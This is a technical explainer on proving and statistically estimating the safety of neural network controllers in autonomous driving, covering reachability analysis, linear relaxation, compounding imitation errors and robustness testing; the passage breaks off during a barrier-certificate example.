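# Formal verification and data-driven risk assessment of neural network controllers in autonomous driving

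## Neural network controllers and the two kinds of guarantee

A neural network controller is a neural network that turns a vehicle's measurements into steering, throttle or brake commands. Engineers train such networks on data instead of writing the control rule by hand. The trained networks often drive well, but good average driving is weak evidence about rare failures. Two families of methods are meant to provide stronger evidence. Formal verification, which comes from computer science, looks for a mathematical proof that a model of the vehicle never breaks a stated requirement. Data-driven risk assessment, which comes from statistics, samples many drives, usually in a simulator, and estimates how often and how badly the vehicle fails. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers both within one framework. Researchers in either family may call a controller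 "safe", but they mean different things and rely on different assumptions.

### The closed loop

The state of a car keeping its lane is a set of numbers that describe its situation at one instant: its distance from the middle of the lane, its heading and its speed. Sensors measure the state, usually imperfectly, and the neural network controller maps the measurement to a command, here a steering angle. The car moves under that command for a fraction of a second and reaches a new state, and the cycle repeats. In control engineering, the plant is everything the controller acts on, here the car on its road, and the closed loop is the controller and plant together.

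Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, write the loop as two equations:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(y(t)), v(t))

y(t) = g(x(t), w(t))

Here x(t) is the state at time step t. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested lane-keeping networks in the driving simulator CARLA and tracked the cross-track error, which is the car's distance from the path it should follow, and the orientation error, which is the angle between its heading and that path. The sensors produce the measurement y(t) according to the function g, and w(t) is the sensor noise. For example, a lane camera might report an offset of 28 cm when the true offset is 30 cm. The function u is the neural network, so u(y(t)) is the steering command. The term v(t) represents outside disturbances to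 the motion, such as a gust or a rut in the road. The function f is the law of motion, which combines the state, command and disturbance into the next state.

A trajectory is the record of states over one run. A specification is a precise requirement that a trajectory either meets or violates, for example that the cross-track error stays below one metre throughout. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define a failure as any violation of the specification. (Many methods also grade how narrowly a trajectory met its specification, with a number known as the robustness value.)

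### The bicycle model

The function f has to come from somewhere. A common choice for cars is the kinematic bicycle model, which replaces the two front wheels with a single wheel in the middle of the front axle, does the same at the rear, and assumes that each wheel rolls exactly where it points. Let p and q be the coordinates of the car's centre of mass, ψ its heading, s its speed, a its acceleration and σ the steering angle of the front wheel. The lengths l_f and l_r run from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles. Then

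dp/dt = s · cos(ψ + γ)

dq/dt = s · sin(ψ + γ)

dψ/dt = (s / l_r) · sin γ

ds/dt = a

γ = arctan( l_r / (l_f + l_r) · tan σ )

where γ is the angle between the car's long axis and the direction in which its centre of mass travels. Mass and tyre forces do not appear. The only constants to measure are the two lengths, which for the Hyundai Azera that Kong, Pfeiffer and colleagues, in *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design*, drove on a test track came to 1.105 m and 1.738 m.

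With those numbers, we can work through one cycle of the loop. Suppose the car travels at 13.8 m/s, parallel to its lane but 30 cm too far right, and the network outputs a steering angle of two degrees to the left. Then γ is about 1.2 degrees and the heading turns at about 9.7 degrees per second. A tenth of a second later, the car is 27 cm too far right and points one degree to the left. The sensors measure the new state, and the network computes the next steering angle.

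Kong and colleagues tested the bicycle model by feeding it the recorded inputs of a real drive, at an average of 13.8 m/s, and comparing predicted with measured positions. With a time step of 100 ms, the model was off by an average of 8 cm after 200 ms and 40 cm after 800 ms. A more detailed model with tyre forces was off by 27 cm after 800 ms. Lengthening the bicycle model's time step to 200 ms reduced its error after 800 ms to 33 cm, because the longer step makes simulated turns slightly too wide, which partly compensates for the tyre slip that widens real turns and that the model leaves out.

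Slip grows with speed and with tighter turns, so the model is accurate only within a limited range. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) puts the limit at a lateral acceleration of 0.5μg, based on a comparison with a much more detailed vehicle simulation. Here μ is the friction coefficient of the road and g is gravitational acceleration. The gentle two-degree turn above produces about 2.3 m/s², so the model applies at μ = 1, where the limit is 4.9 m/s², but not at μ = 0.4, where the limit is just under 2 m/s².

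### How such controllers are trained

Engineers train these networks in two main ways. In imitation learning, they record an expert, either a human driver or an existing controller, and fit the network to reproduce the expert's command for each measurement. In reinforcement learning, they define a reward, a number that scores what happens during a run, and an algorithm adjusts the network over many trial runs to raise the total. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) notes that learning from recorded demonstrations scales more easily to realistic robots, because trial and error requires so much data. Imitation learning can overfit the recorded examples, and reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

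A neural network controller may be trained with little reference to the safety requirement it must meet. For example, Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, trained an emergency-braking network in CARLA for 1,000 runs to stop a car before a stationary obstacle. The reward penalised a collision in proportion to its force and penalised stopping more than five metres short. The safety specification, however, required the time left before a collision to exceed, at every step, the time needed to stop the car under full braking. The reward does not encode this requirement, so a separate method is needed to check whether the trained network meets it.

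That network has only two inputs (distance and speed), two hidden layers of 50 and 30 neurons, and one output, which makes roughly 1,700 adjustable numbers. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists many more uses for learned components in a modern driving system, including object detection, localisation, prediction of other road users' paths and motion planning, as well as low-level control. In such a system, the function g includes how a street turns into camera pixels, and nobody has a usable equation for that. Size is a problem even without cameras. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls scalability the central obstacle and says that the best current solvers do not yet handle the networks and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomy applications. Proofs in this field therefore mostly concern small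 networks that steer or brake, and they cannot be assumed to hold for a commercial robotaxi.

### The formal guarantee

A formal guarantee means that the model's trajectory up to step T meets the specification for every starting state x(0) in a stated set X₀ and every sequence of disturbances v(t) and w(t) in stated sets V and W, respectively.

The guarantee must hold for every state in X₀, which usually contains infinitely many states, so simulation cannot check them all. Verification tools compute a set that contains all states the loop can enter, called the reachable set, and check it against the specification. Tran and colleagues used this method to prove that their braking system meets its specification for 60 steps, or four seconds, whenever the car starts between 97 and 97.5 metres from the obstacle at 25.2 to 25.5 m/s. This guarantee is not probabilistic, and it does not cover a car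 that starts at 96 metres, which needs a separate proof.

This kind of proof requires a complete model, so someone has to write down f, g and u and bound the disturbances before the proof can begin. Cleaveland and colleagues object that such methods often assume full knowledge of the system and do not allow for random components. In the braking example, the plant was a pair of linear equations for distance and speed, plus a second small network that converts brake force into acceleration. Tran and colleagues checked this model by running it and CARLA from the same starting states and comparing the results, so the evidence that it matches the simulator comes from a number of runs, unlike the deductive proof about the model itself.

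If the disturbance set V is large enough to cover everything the equations leave out, the proof covers the real car too. Choosing such a V requires a bound on the model's error, but measurements like those of Kong and colleagues give means and standard deviations, which are not bounds. A larger V also makes the proof harder because it enlarges the reachable set.

### The statistical guarantee

Under a statistical guarantee, the probability that a new run violates the specification is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ over the sampled runs.

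In the simplest case, engineers draw N runs at random and none violates the specification. If the true probability of violation were larger than ε, the chance of this happening would be below (1 − ε)^N, so they choose N large enough to make (1 − ε)^N at most δ. This takes 299 runs for ε = 1% and δ = 5%, and 2,995 runs for ε = 0.1% and the same δ.

The inner probability, ε, concerns the next drive, while the outer probability, δ, concerns the test campaign. By bad luck, the engineers may have drawn 299 easy runs from a controller that fails 3% of the time. If many teams each ran such a campaign and computed a bound from it, at least 95% of the bounds would be correct in the long run, but no team could tell from its own data whether its bound was wrong. More runs can reduce ε or δ, but no finite number can bring either to zero.

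Conformal prediction, the technique that Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues survey, usually combines the two probabilities into one, giving a guarantee averaged over both the test runs and the next run. After 19 independent drives, the chance is at least 95% that the twentieth strays no farther from the lane centre than the worst of the 19. If the probabilities are kept separate, engineers need 59 drives to have 95% confidence that at most 5% of future drives will stray farther than the worst one seen. The 19-drive guarantee is weaker because it does not limit how often the engineers end up with a poor bound.

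Computer scientists call the general approach statistical model checking. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes it as treating each simulated run as a yes-or-no trial and drawing a statistical conclusion from the tally. The approach is convenient because the system only has to be executable, so the function f can be a simulator that nobody could analyse on paper.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, found that many tools compute confidence intervals from the textbook normal approximation. These intervals miss the true probability more often than their stated confidence allows. For example, if a controller has no failures in its test runs, even if there are only ten, the interval for its failure probability contains only zero, which would mean that failure is impossible. Budde and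 colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which has at least its stated confidence whatever the true probability is.

The main assumption is that the runs are independent and come from the same fixed distribution as future drives. Somebody chose that distribution by deciding how starting positions, gusts and sensor errors vary in the simulator. If they vary differently on real roads, the bound no longer applies. Legay and Delahaye also warn about systems with choices that have no assigned probabilities. For example, if nobody can say how likely a pedestrian is to step off the kerb, there is no distribution to sample from. A formal proof can handle this case because it covers both possibilities, whether the pedestrian steps off or not.

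A proof shows that the model's probability of violation is zero for every distribution that stays within the stated sets, which no number of violation-free runs can show. However, the statistical bound is available for systems too complicated to prove anything about, including a physical car on a track. The bound applies per run, so if each run is one minute of driving, ε = 0.1% still permits a violation about every 17 hours on average. It also counts violations without regard to severity, so some researchers prefer risk measures, which summarise how bad the worst runs are.

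### Verification, testing and robust training

Ordinary testing also runs the vehicle many times, but without a sampling plan that would support a bound. Much of it is deliberately unrepresentative. In falsification, engineers search for a starting state or disturbance that makes the controller fail. One failure proves that the controller violates its specification. If the search finds none, it offers no guarantee, as Manganaris and colleagues point out, because the next search might find one.

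Formal verification, by contrast, can prove that a controller is safe but may be unable to show that it is unsafe. The reachable set that a tool computes is usually larger than the true one, so it may overlap the unsafe region even when the true set does not. For this reason, the algorithm of Tran and colleagues returns only "safe" or "uncertain". In practice, engineers use both methods on the same controller, one to look for a proof and the other to look for a counterexample.

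Training for robustness changes the controller instead of assessing it. Engineers may add noise or adversarial inputs during training, and the resulting network may well fail less often, but how much less is unknown until someone tests or verifies it. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines training with verification, and describes training methods that produce controllers that are easier to verify. One method trains the controller on each counterexample found during verification and repeats the cycle until a proof succeeds.

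## Fragility of neural networks in a control loop

Lindemann and colleagues give two reasons for assessing the risk of neural network controllers. The networks are fragile, meaning a small change in input can greatly change the output, and their training data have long tails, meaning many rare conditions with few examples of each. The argument for verification adds that, in a closed loop, a wrong command moves the car into states that the training data do not cover, where further errors are more likely. A good average test score therefore puts no limit on how often or how badly the car fails. The main objection is that feedback can correct a wrong command before it does any harm.

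### Sensitivity to small input changes

The usual measure of a network's sensitivity is its Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

|u(y) − u(y′)| ≤ L · |y − y′|

for every pair of measurements y and y′. Suppose a lane-keeping network has an L of 10 degrees of steering per metre of measured offset. A sensor error of 2 cm can then change the steering command by at most 0.2 degrees. If L were 500, the same error could change the command by 10 degrees, but it need not, because L describes the steepest place in the whole input range and the network may be flat elsewhere. Engineers sometimes want a steep place. An emergency-braking controller, for example, has to go from no braking to full braking over a short distance.

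Sampling can give a lower bound on a network's Lipschitz constant L, but not an upper bound. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a test with random noise of size 0.05 in the measurements. One network's output occasionally moved by more than 0.2, so its L is at least 4. Another network's output never moved by more than 0.15, but its L may still be larger than 3, since untested noise might move the output further.

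Deliberately chosen changes to a network's input can affect its output much more than random ones. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that people noticed no difference. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy attributed them to the way many small changes add up. Suppose that, for small changes, the output is roughly a weighted sum of n inputs, that all the weights have size m, and that each input changes by d, up or down. If the signs of the changes are random, their effects mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by about √n · m · d. If every change pushes the output in the same direction, it moves by n · m · d, which is √n times as far.

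For camera images, n is very large. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) drove a Volkswagen Passat with a network that turns an image of 800 by 264 pixels into a steering command. With three colour values per pixel, n is about 634,000, so a chosen change could move the command roughly 800 times as far as random noise of the same size. For the two-input braking network of Tran and colleagues, the factor is 1.4. Real networks are not exactly weighted sums, so these factors are only a guide.

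Ordinary image changes can also greatly alter the steering command for a single image. When Lambertenghi and colleagues changed the white balance of recorded images, the average command barely changed, but the command for at least one image shifted by 61 degrees at the steering wheel.

### Rare conditions in the training data

Training minimises an average error over the training set, so a condition that makes up 0.1% of the images has little influence on the trained network. The Passat's network learned from 150 drives along one street in autumn, and Lambertenghi and colleagues tested it on the same street in winter. It completed all three runs in ordinary conditions, but only one of the twelve runs with a wet road, mud on the windscreen, raindrops or sun glare. All three runs in sun glare ended in a collision.

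They then added a copy of each training image, altered with effects such as simulated rain, blur or noise, and retrained the network. The retrained network completed all 15 runs, which suggests that gaps in the training data had caused most of the failures. But these runs are weak evidence that the new network is safe. Three successful runs in sun glare show, with 95% confidence, only that its probability of failure there is below 63%.

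*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) isolates the effect of unfamiliar scenes in the CARLA simulator, using 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something absent from standard CARLA, such as an animal crossing where a pedestrian normally would. Across seven end-to-end driving models and other learned planners, the average success rate was 22.8% lower, in relative terms, on the unfamiliar routes than on the familiar ones. The success rate of SimLingo, which combines vision with a language model, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%.

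The unfamiliar routes were drivable, since a rule-based driver succeeded on 95.3% of them. The researchers had extended this driver to handle the routes, and it had access to the simulator's internal data. Poor vision cannot fully explain the decline, because PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that receives the exact positions of surrounding objects, fell from 85.0% to 58.0%. The four strongest models did worst where the scene required unfamiliar behaviour, such as stopping for a completely blocked road. Because the researchers deliberately chose unusual scenes, their results measure how much unfamiliarity reduces performance, not how often a car would encounter it on the road.

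### Compounding errors

A network that learns by imitation trains on states the expert visited. Once it makes a mistake, it may reach states the expert never visited and make more mistakes there. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived a bound on how much worse the network can perform than the expert, and showed that this bound grows with the square of the run's length.

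Suppose each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the network chooses a wrong command with probability η per step in the states the expert visits. Over T steps, the network's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²η. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains this bound intuitively. The first error falls on step t with probability η(1 − η)^(t−1), and a network that never recovers then incurs the full penalty on each of the T − t + 1 remaining steps.

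For example, take a network that issues ten commands per second and errs once in 10,000 steps, so that η = 0.0001. A one-minute run has 600 steps. If each error spoiled only its own step, the expected number of spoiled steps would be 0.06. If the network never recovered from an error, it would be about 18. Doubling the run to two minutes doubles the first figure to 0.12 but nearly quadruples the second, to about 69.

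Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the extra cost grows quadratically with the number of steps T in some problems, and they show when it grows only linearly. Let r be the largest extra cost that one wrong command can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the network errs with probability η in the states it reaches when it is in control, the expected extra cost is at most rTη. If the expert can always recover with an extra cost of at most five steps, the expected extra cost of the one-minute run is at most 0.3 steps instead of 18.

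Their training method, DAgger, is meant to achieve this low error rate in the states the network itself reaches. The network drives, the expert supplies the right command for each state it reaches, the network retrains on the enlarged data set, and the cycle repeats. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) also trains a driving model on situations that arise under its own control, and the resulting model's success rate on the unfamiliar Fail2Drive routes was about 11 percentage points higher than SimLingo's. With DAgger, r can still be as large as the run itself if even the expert could not recover from a mistake, and growth is then quadratic again.

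Ross and Bagnell's result treats each command as either right or wrong. This suits a game with a few buttons, but a steering network almost never outputs exactly the expert's angle, so η would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless. For continuous commands, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs systems in which disturbances die out quickly by themselves, and proves that the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator trained only on recorded demonstrations can still grow exponentially with the length of the run. The demonstrations are compatible with two laws of motion, and an imitator that copies the expert well makes the system unstable under one of them.

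In simulations of such a system, sending no command eventually did better than every learned controller. This is a worst case and does not mean that errors grow exponentially in a typical car. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that plain imitation works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states, and that errors grew less in their simulations when the network committed to several commands at a time.

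### What a test average leaves out

Many published scores come from open-loop tests, in which a network receives recorded measurements and its commands don't affect the measurements it receives next. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with strong open-loop scores often suffer cascading errors when they actually drive.

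Lambertenghi and colleagues measured how well open-loop error predicts failure on the road. They altered the Passat's camera images in about 40 ways, at up to five strengths, first on recorded data and then while the car drove at 20 km/h. The rank correlation between steering error on the recordings and failure on the road was 0.56, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. None of the five combinations of alteration and strength with the largest steering error was among the five with the highest failure rate. This comparison is less reliable than the correlation, because each combination seems to have had only one run on the road, so many tie for the highest failure rate.

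Closed-loop averages can hide rare failures. Suppose a controller always crashes in a condition that occurs once in 1,000 drives, and never crashes otherwise. Its success rate is 99.9%, and a test of 1,000 random drives has a 37% chance of missing the condition. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao et al., 2026) tested four learned controllers in critical scenes, such as a car braking suddenly ahead or driving the wrong way. Their average success rates ranged from 22% to 37%. RAP-ResNet had achieved leading results on a standard benchmark but succeeded in only 31% of these scenes. Low scores are unsurprising because the scenes came from programs that generate difficult situations, but the benchmark average was a poor guide to them.

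Testing only the hardest cases is not enough, because an autopilot that passes them can still fail easier ones. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) ran eight autopilots through merges, lane changes and intersections, varying the distances to other vehicles. All four end-to-end autopilots sometimes failed a test that was easier than one they had passed. In the types of scenario where this happened, it affected 1.7% to 7.3% of tests. Apollo, which has separate modules for perception and planning, had the same problem in 3.9% of lane-change tests.

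### Whether feedback corrects the error

If a wrong command moves the car 5 cm to the left, the next measurement shows the change, and the controller can steer back. A simple model of this is

e(t+1) = a · e(t) + d

where e is the car's offset from its path, d is the push that the network's error adds at each step, and a is the factor by which the loop shrinks or enlarges an existing offset. If a = 0.9 and d = 1 cm, a car that starts on its path never strays more than 10 cm. If a = 1.05, it is 3.5 metres off after 60 steps. The value of a depends on the network and the plant together, so the network's errors alone do not determine whether the car crashes.

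Some experiments support the objection. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes earlier work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks that made an object detector miss more than 70% of its targets could still have no effect on the vehicle once tracking, planning and control were included. On the Passat, simulated raindrops at full strength caused a large steering error on recorded images (the mean squared error across strengths was 0.80), but the car still completed its route.

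In other tests, the same car failed even though the errors on recordings were smaller. Image compression caused less than half as much error, 0.35, but made the car oversteer and fail at each of the three highest compression strengths. With a filter that caused an error of only 0.10, the car collided after 96% of the route. Failures clustered at a few places, including curves and stretches beside parked cars, where there was little room to correct a mistake.

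This fragility is not limited to neural networks. Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested a system that finds obstacles by grouping laser measurements geometrically. Under one kind of noise, the system kept 96% of its detections on recordings, but the car failed at all three noise strengths.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disturbed only some of the camera images, which gives a controller time to recover between disturbances. They tested two end-to-end models, TransFuser and InterFuser, on a 1,130-metre route in CARLA at 20 images per second. The driving score below is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

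| Disturbance to the camera images | TransFuser | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur, every image | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur, every 4th image | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur, every 11th image | 36 | 70 |
| Strong interference, every image | 0.3 | 60 |
| Strong interference, every 4th image | 100 | 12.6 |
| Strong interference, every 11th image | 21.6 | 100 |

TransFuser lost almost two thirds of its score even when ten clean images followed each blurred one. InterFuser lost much less, and Sahu and colleagues credit its additional safety controller, which restricts the commands. These restrictions also made InterFuser stop needlessly and run out of time in the undisturbed run. The interference results follow no clear pattern, and InterFuser scored better with some interference than without. With only one route, such differences may be mostly chance. *ReasonBreak* (2026) notes a similar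 effect in attacks on driving models that reason in words, where a disturbance can hide one failure while causing another.

Feedback can only help while a safe command still exists. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, call a state recoverable if the vehicle can safely return from it, in finite time, to states that the original controller can handle. Their method overrides the network only when the state is recoverable but the network's own commands would eventually make it unsafe. In simulated city driving, it reduced safety incidents by 48%, so in roughly half of the incidents, better commands than the network's could have kept the vehicle safe.

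### Where proof is needed and where estimates suffice

Small, deliberately chosen disturbances call for a worst-case proof because they have no natural probability distribution, and random tests are likely to miss the most harmful ones when the network has many inputs. The proof has to cover the closed loop, since a bound on the network's sensitivity does not show whether the plant will shrink or enlarge an error. Such a proof can also rule out compounding errors, up to the last time step it covers.

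Engineers need tail estimates, which describe the worst part of the distribution of outcomes, to assess rare conditions such as sun glare. They cannot specify the set of all camera images with glare, but they can sample drives in glare and estimate how common it is. Sampled drives also include accumulated errors without anyone having to model them, but only over the length of drive tested. Because compounding errors can quadruple the expected loss when the length doubles, a low risk over one minute does not establish a low risk over ten.

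## Proving that a controlled vehicle cannot reach an unsafe state

A verification tool computes the reachable set one control step at a time, beginning with the set of possible starting states. At each step, it bounds the commands the network can output over the current set, then bounds how the vehicle can move under those commands. Each computed set is an over-approximation, usually larger than the true set, and the main difficulty is keeping the excess small.

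### Bounding the network alone

Many controller networks consist of ReLU neurons. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

u = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

For negative x, the second term is 0 and u rises from 0 to 1. For positive x, the two terms differ by 1, so u = 1. The true range of the output is therefore [0, 1].

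Interval propagation computes the range of each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it. In the example, ReLU(x + 1) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], so their difference lies in [−1, 2]. This interval contains every possible output but is three times as wide as the true range. An output of −1 would require x to be −1 in the first neuron and 1 in the second. The method cannot exclude this because it does not track that both neurons receive the same x.

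Linear relaxation keeps that record. It encloses each neuron between two straight lines instead of two numbers. If z can range from a negative value l to a positive value m, then

α · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ m · (z − l) / (m − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The best-known method of this kind, CROWN, starts at the network's output and works backward, replacing each neuron with whichever of its two lines gives a valid bound, until only the inputs remain. According to Li and colleagues, one such pass takes about as long as the backward pass that computes gradients in ordinary training. The method also needs l and m for every neuron, which it can find by running the same procedure on the earlier part of the network.

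In the example, x + 1 is never negative, so the first neuron is exactly x + 1. The second lies between αx and (x + 1)/2. Substituting both gives

(x + 1)/2 ≤ u ≤ (1 − α)x + 1

The lower bound is never below 0. The upper bound reaches 2 with α = 0 but is 1 everywhere with α = 1, so the second choice gives the true range [0, 1]. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically. In larger networks, the bounds are rarely exact even with the best slopes, because the gaps between the lines add up over many neurons.

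When the bounds are too loose to settle the question, tools use branch-and-bound, which cuts the input range into pieces and bounds each piece separately. Splitting the example at x = 0 narrows even the plain interval result to [0, 2], because the left half gives [0, 1] and the right half gives [0, 2]. With pieces of width 0.1, the result is [0, 1.1]. The tool then splits only the pieces whose bounds are still inconclusive. α,β-CROWN, the tool that Li and colleagues describe, can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. It usually splits the input with the most influence on the bound, measured by the input's coefficient times the width of its range.

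Splitting inputs works well for controllers that take only a few measurements, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each of 12 inputs into ten parts would produce a trillion pieces. For networks with many inputs, tools can split on neurons instead, treating z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases.

### Why exact answers can be expensive

Splitting every neuron into its two cases would always give an exact answer, because the network is a linear function once each neuron's sign is known, and linear problems are easy to solve. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, or about 10²⁴ for the 80 neurons in the braking network of Tran and colleagues.

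Tools can often rule out most combinations of active and inactive neurons early, but no known method does so quickly for every network. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given requirement. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, here by running the network on the input, but no known algorithm always finds one in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

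The reason is that ReLU neurons can encode logic. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it computes "a or b or c". Two more neurons can force an input x between 0 and 1 to be a logical value, because ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) equals ½ only if x is 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve any logic puzzle made of such clauses, and these puzzles are a standard NP-complete problem. This is a statement about the worst case, and many trained controllers are far easier.

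Researchers compare network verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports results for seven tools on 25 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, so a tool that guessed would need to be right about 94% of the time to break even. The smallest networks had about 100 parameters and the largest had 138 million, although some of the problems for the largest involved changing only a single pixel. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced the next edition for July 2026.

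These benchmarks ask about one pass through a network, not about the closed loop.

### Closing the loop

In a closed loop, the set that a tool computes at one step is the input to the next, so any excess carries over. Suppose the state is a single number x, the plant moves it according to

x⁺ = x + 0.5u

where x⁺ is the next state, and the network outputs exactly u = −x. Then x⁺ = 0.5x, and an interval of starting states halves in width at every step. Now suppose the tool records only that x and u each lie in [−1, 1], without the link between them. It has to allow for x = 1 together with u = 1, so it computes [−1.5, 1.5], and the interval grows by a factor of 1.5 per step instead of halving. After ten steps, the true range is about ±0.001 and the computed range is about ±58. The controller is perfectly stable, but the analysis cannot show it.

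Taylor models are one way to preserve the link between the state x and the control input u. A Taylor model describes the state as a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error. Let z in [−1, 1] stand for the unknown starting state. Then x = z, linear relaxation of the network gives u = −z, and substituting both into the update equation gives x⁺ = 0.5z. The overestimate disappears because x and u are both expressions in the same z.

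A vehicle moves continuously between commands, so the tool also has to enclose the solution of a differential equation. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, describe the standard procedure, which first guesses a polynomial and then proves a bound on its error. For dx/dt = −x over a tenth of a second, starting from x₀ in [−1, 1], a first guess is x₀(1 − t). The tool assumes that the true solution differs from this guess by at most r, inserts the guess plus this error into the equation and integrates. The result differs from the guess by at most 0.005 + 0.1r. With r = 0.006, this bound is 0.0056. Because it is smaller than r, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution lies within 0.006 of the guess. If the bound had been larger than r, the tool would have tried a larger r or a shorter time step.

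The shape of the sets matters too. Suppose the plant rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at each step. After eight steps, every state is back where it started. But if the tool encloses each rotated square in a new upright square, the sides grow by a factor of 1.41 per step and are 16 times too long after eight steps. Zonotopes avoid this problem. Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, define a zonotope as all points

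c + α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ

where c is the centre, the vectors v₁ to vₙ set the shape, and each coefficient αᵢ ranges from −1 to 1. To rotate a zonotope exactly, the tool rotates c and the vectors.

Zonotopes are always convex, but the set of positions a turning car can reach may be curved like a banana. Polynomial zonotopes allow products of the coefficients, so they can represent curved sets, such as all points (α, α²), without including the space around them. They also preserve the link between the state x and the command u, because the same coefficients appear in the descriptions of both. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, and many operations on them take only polynomial time.

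### Why error still accumulates

Even a Taylor model loses part of the link between x and u at every step, because its remainder is a plain interval. In the earlier example, x⁺ = x + 0.5u, suppose the tool can only show that the network's output u lies within 0.1 of −x. After one step, the Taylor model is 0.5z plus a remainder of ±0.05. At the next step, the tool doesn't account for the network counteracting the part of x in the remainder, so a remainder of size r becomes 1.5r + 0.05. After ten steps, the remainder is about 5.7. If the tool also tracked the link for the remainder, r would become 0.5r + 0.05, which never exceeds 0.1. More elaborate tools do this for a limited number of steps by treating recent remainders as extra variables, which takes more time and memory.

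Shen and Chou measured the growth for a simulated four-rotor drone under a neural network controller. They compared the volume of the computed set with that of a set obtained by simulating many starting states, which is somewhat smaller than the true set. The median ratio was 1.9 over their original horizon and 18.6 over a horizon five times as long, excluding the 42% of cases in which the computed set became infinitely large. Splitting the starting set into eight parts reduced the longer-horizon ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite cases to 24%. In a separate comparison on the same kind of drone, immrax, a fast tool based on plain intervals, did worse, returning infinite sets in up to 95% of cases.

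Splitting the starting set helps, as it does with a single network, because lines and low-degree polynomials fit better over a small region. It also has the same drawback, since the number of pieces multiplies with each additional dimension.

A tool can also work backward from the unsafe region and compute all states from which the vehicle might enter it. If no starting state is among them, the vehicle is safe. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, note that researchers have studied this approach much less than forward analysis, partly because it is hard to find every input for which a network produces a given output. They combined the two, which can shorten the part of the trajectory each has to cover, and found that this improved on existing reachability methods.

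### Barrier certificates

Another kind of proof needs no step-by-step sets. A barrier certificate is a function h of the state that is at least zero at every starting state and negative at every unsafe one. If h can never fall below zero while the controller is in charge, the vehicle can never become unsafe. Li and colleagues give a sufficient condition:

dh/dt ≥ −k · h wherever h ≥ 0

for some positive constant k. The value of h may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero.

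For example, consider a car approaching a stationary obstacle at distance D and speed v, with brakes that can slow it by at most b. Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), so a natural choice is

h = D − v²/(2b)

which is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. If the network commands the acceleration a, the condition becomes

v · (1 + a/b) ≤ k · h

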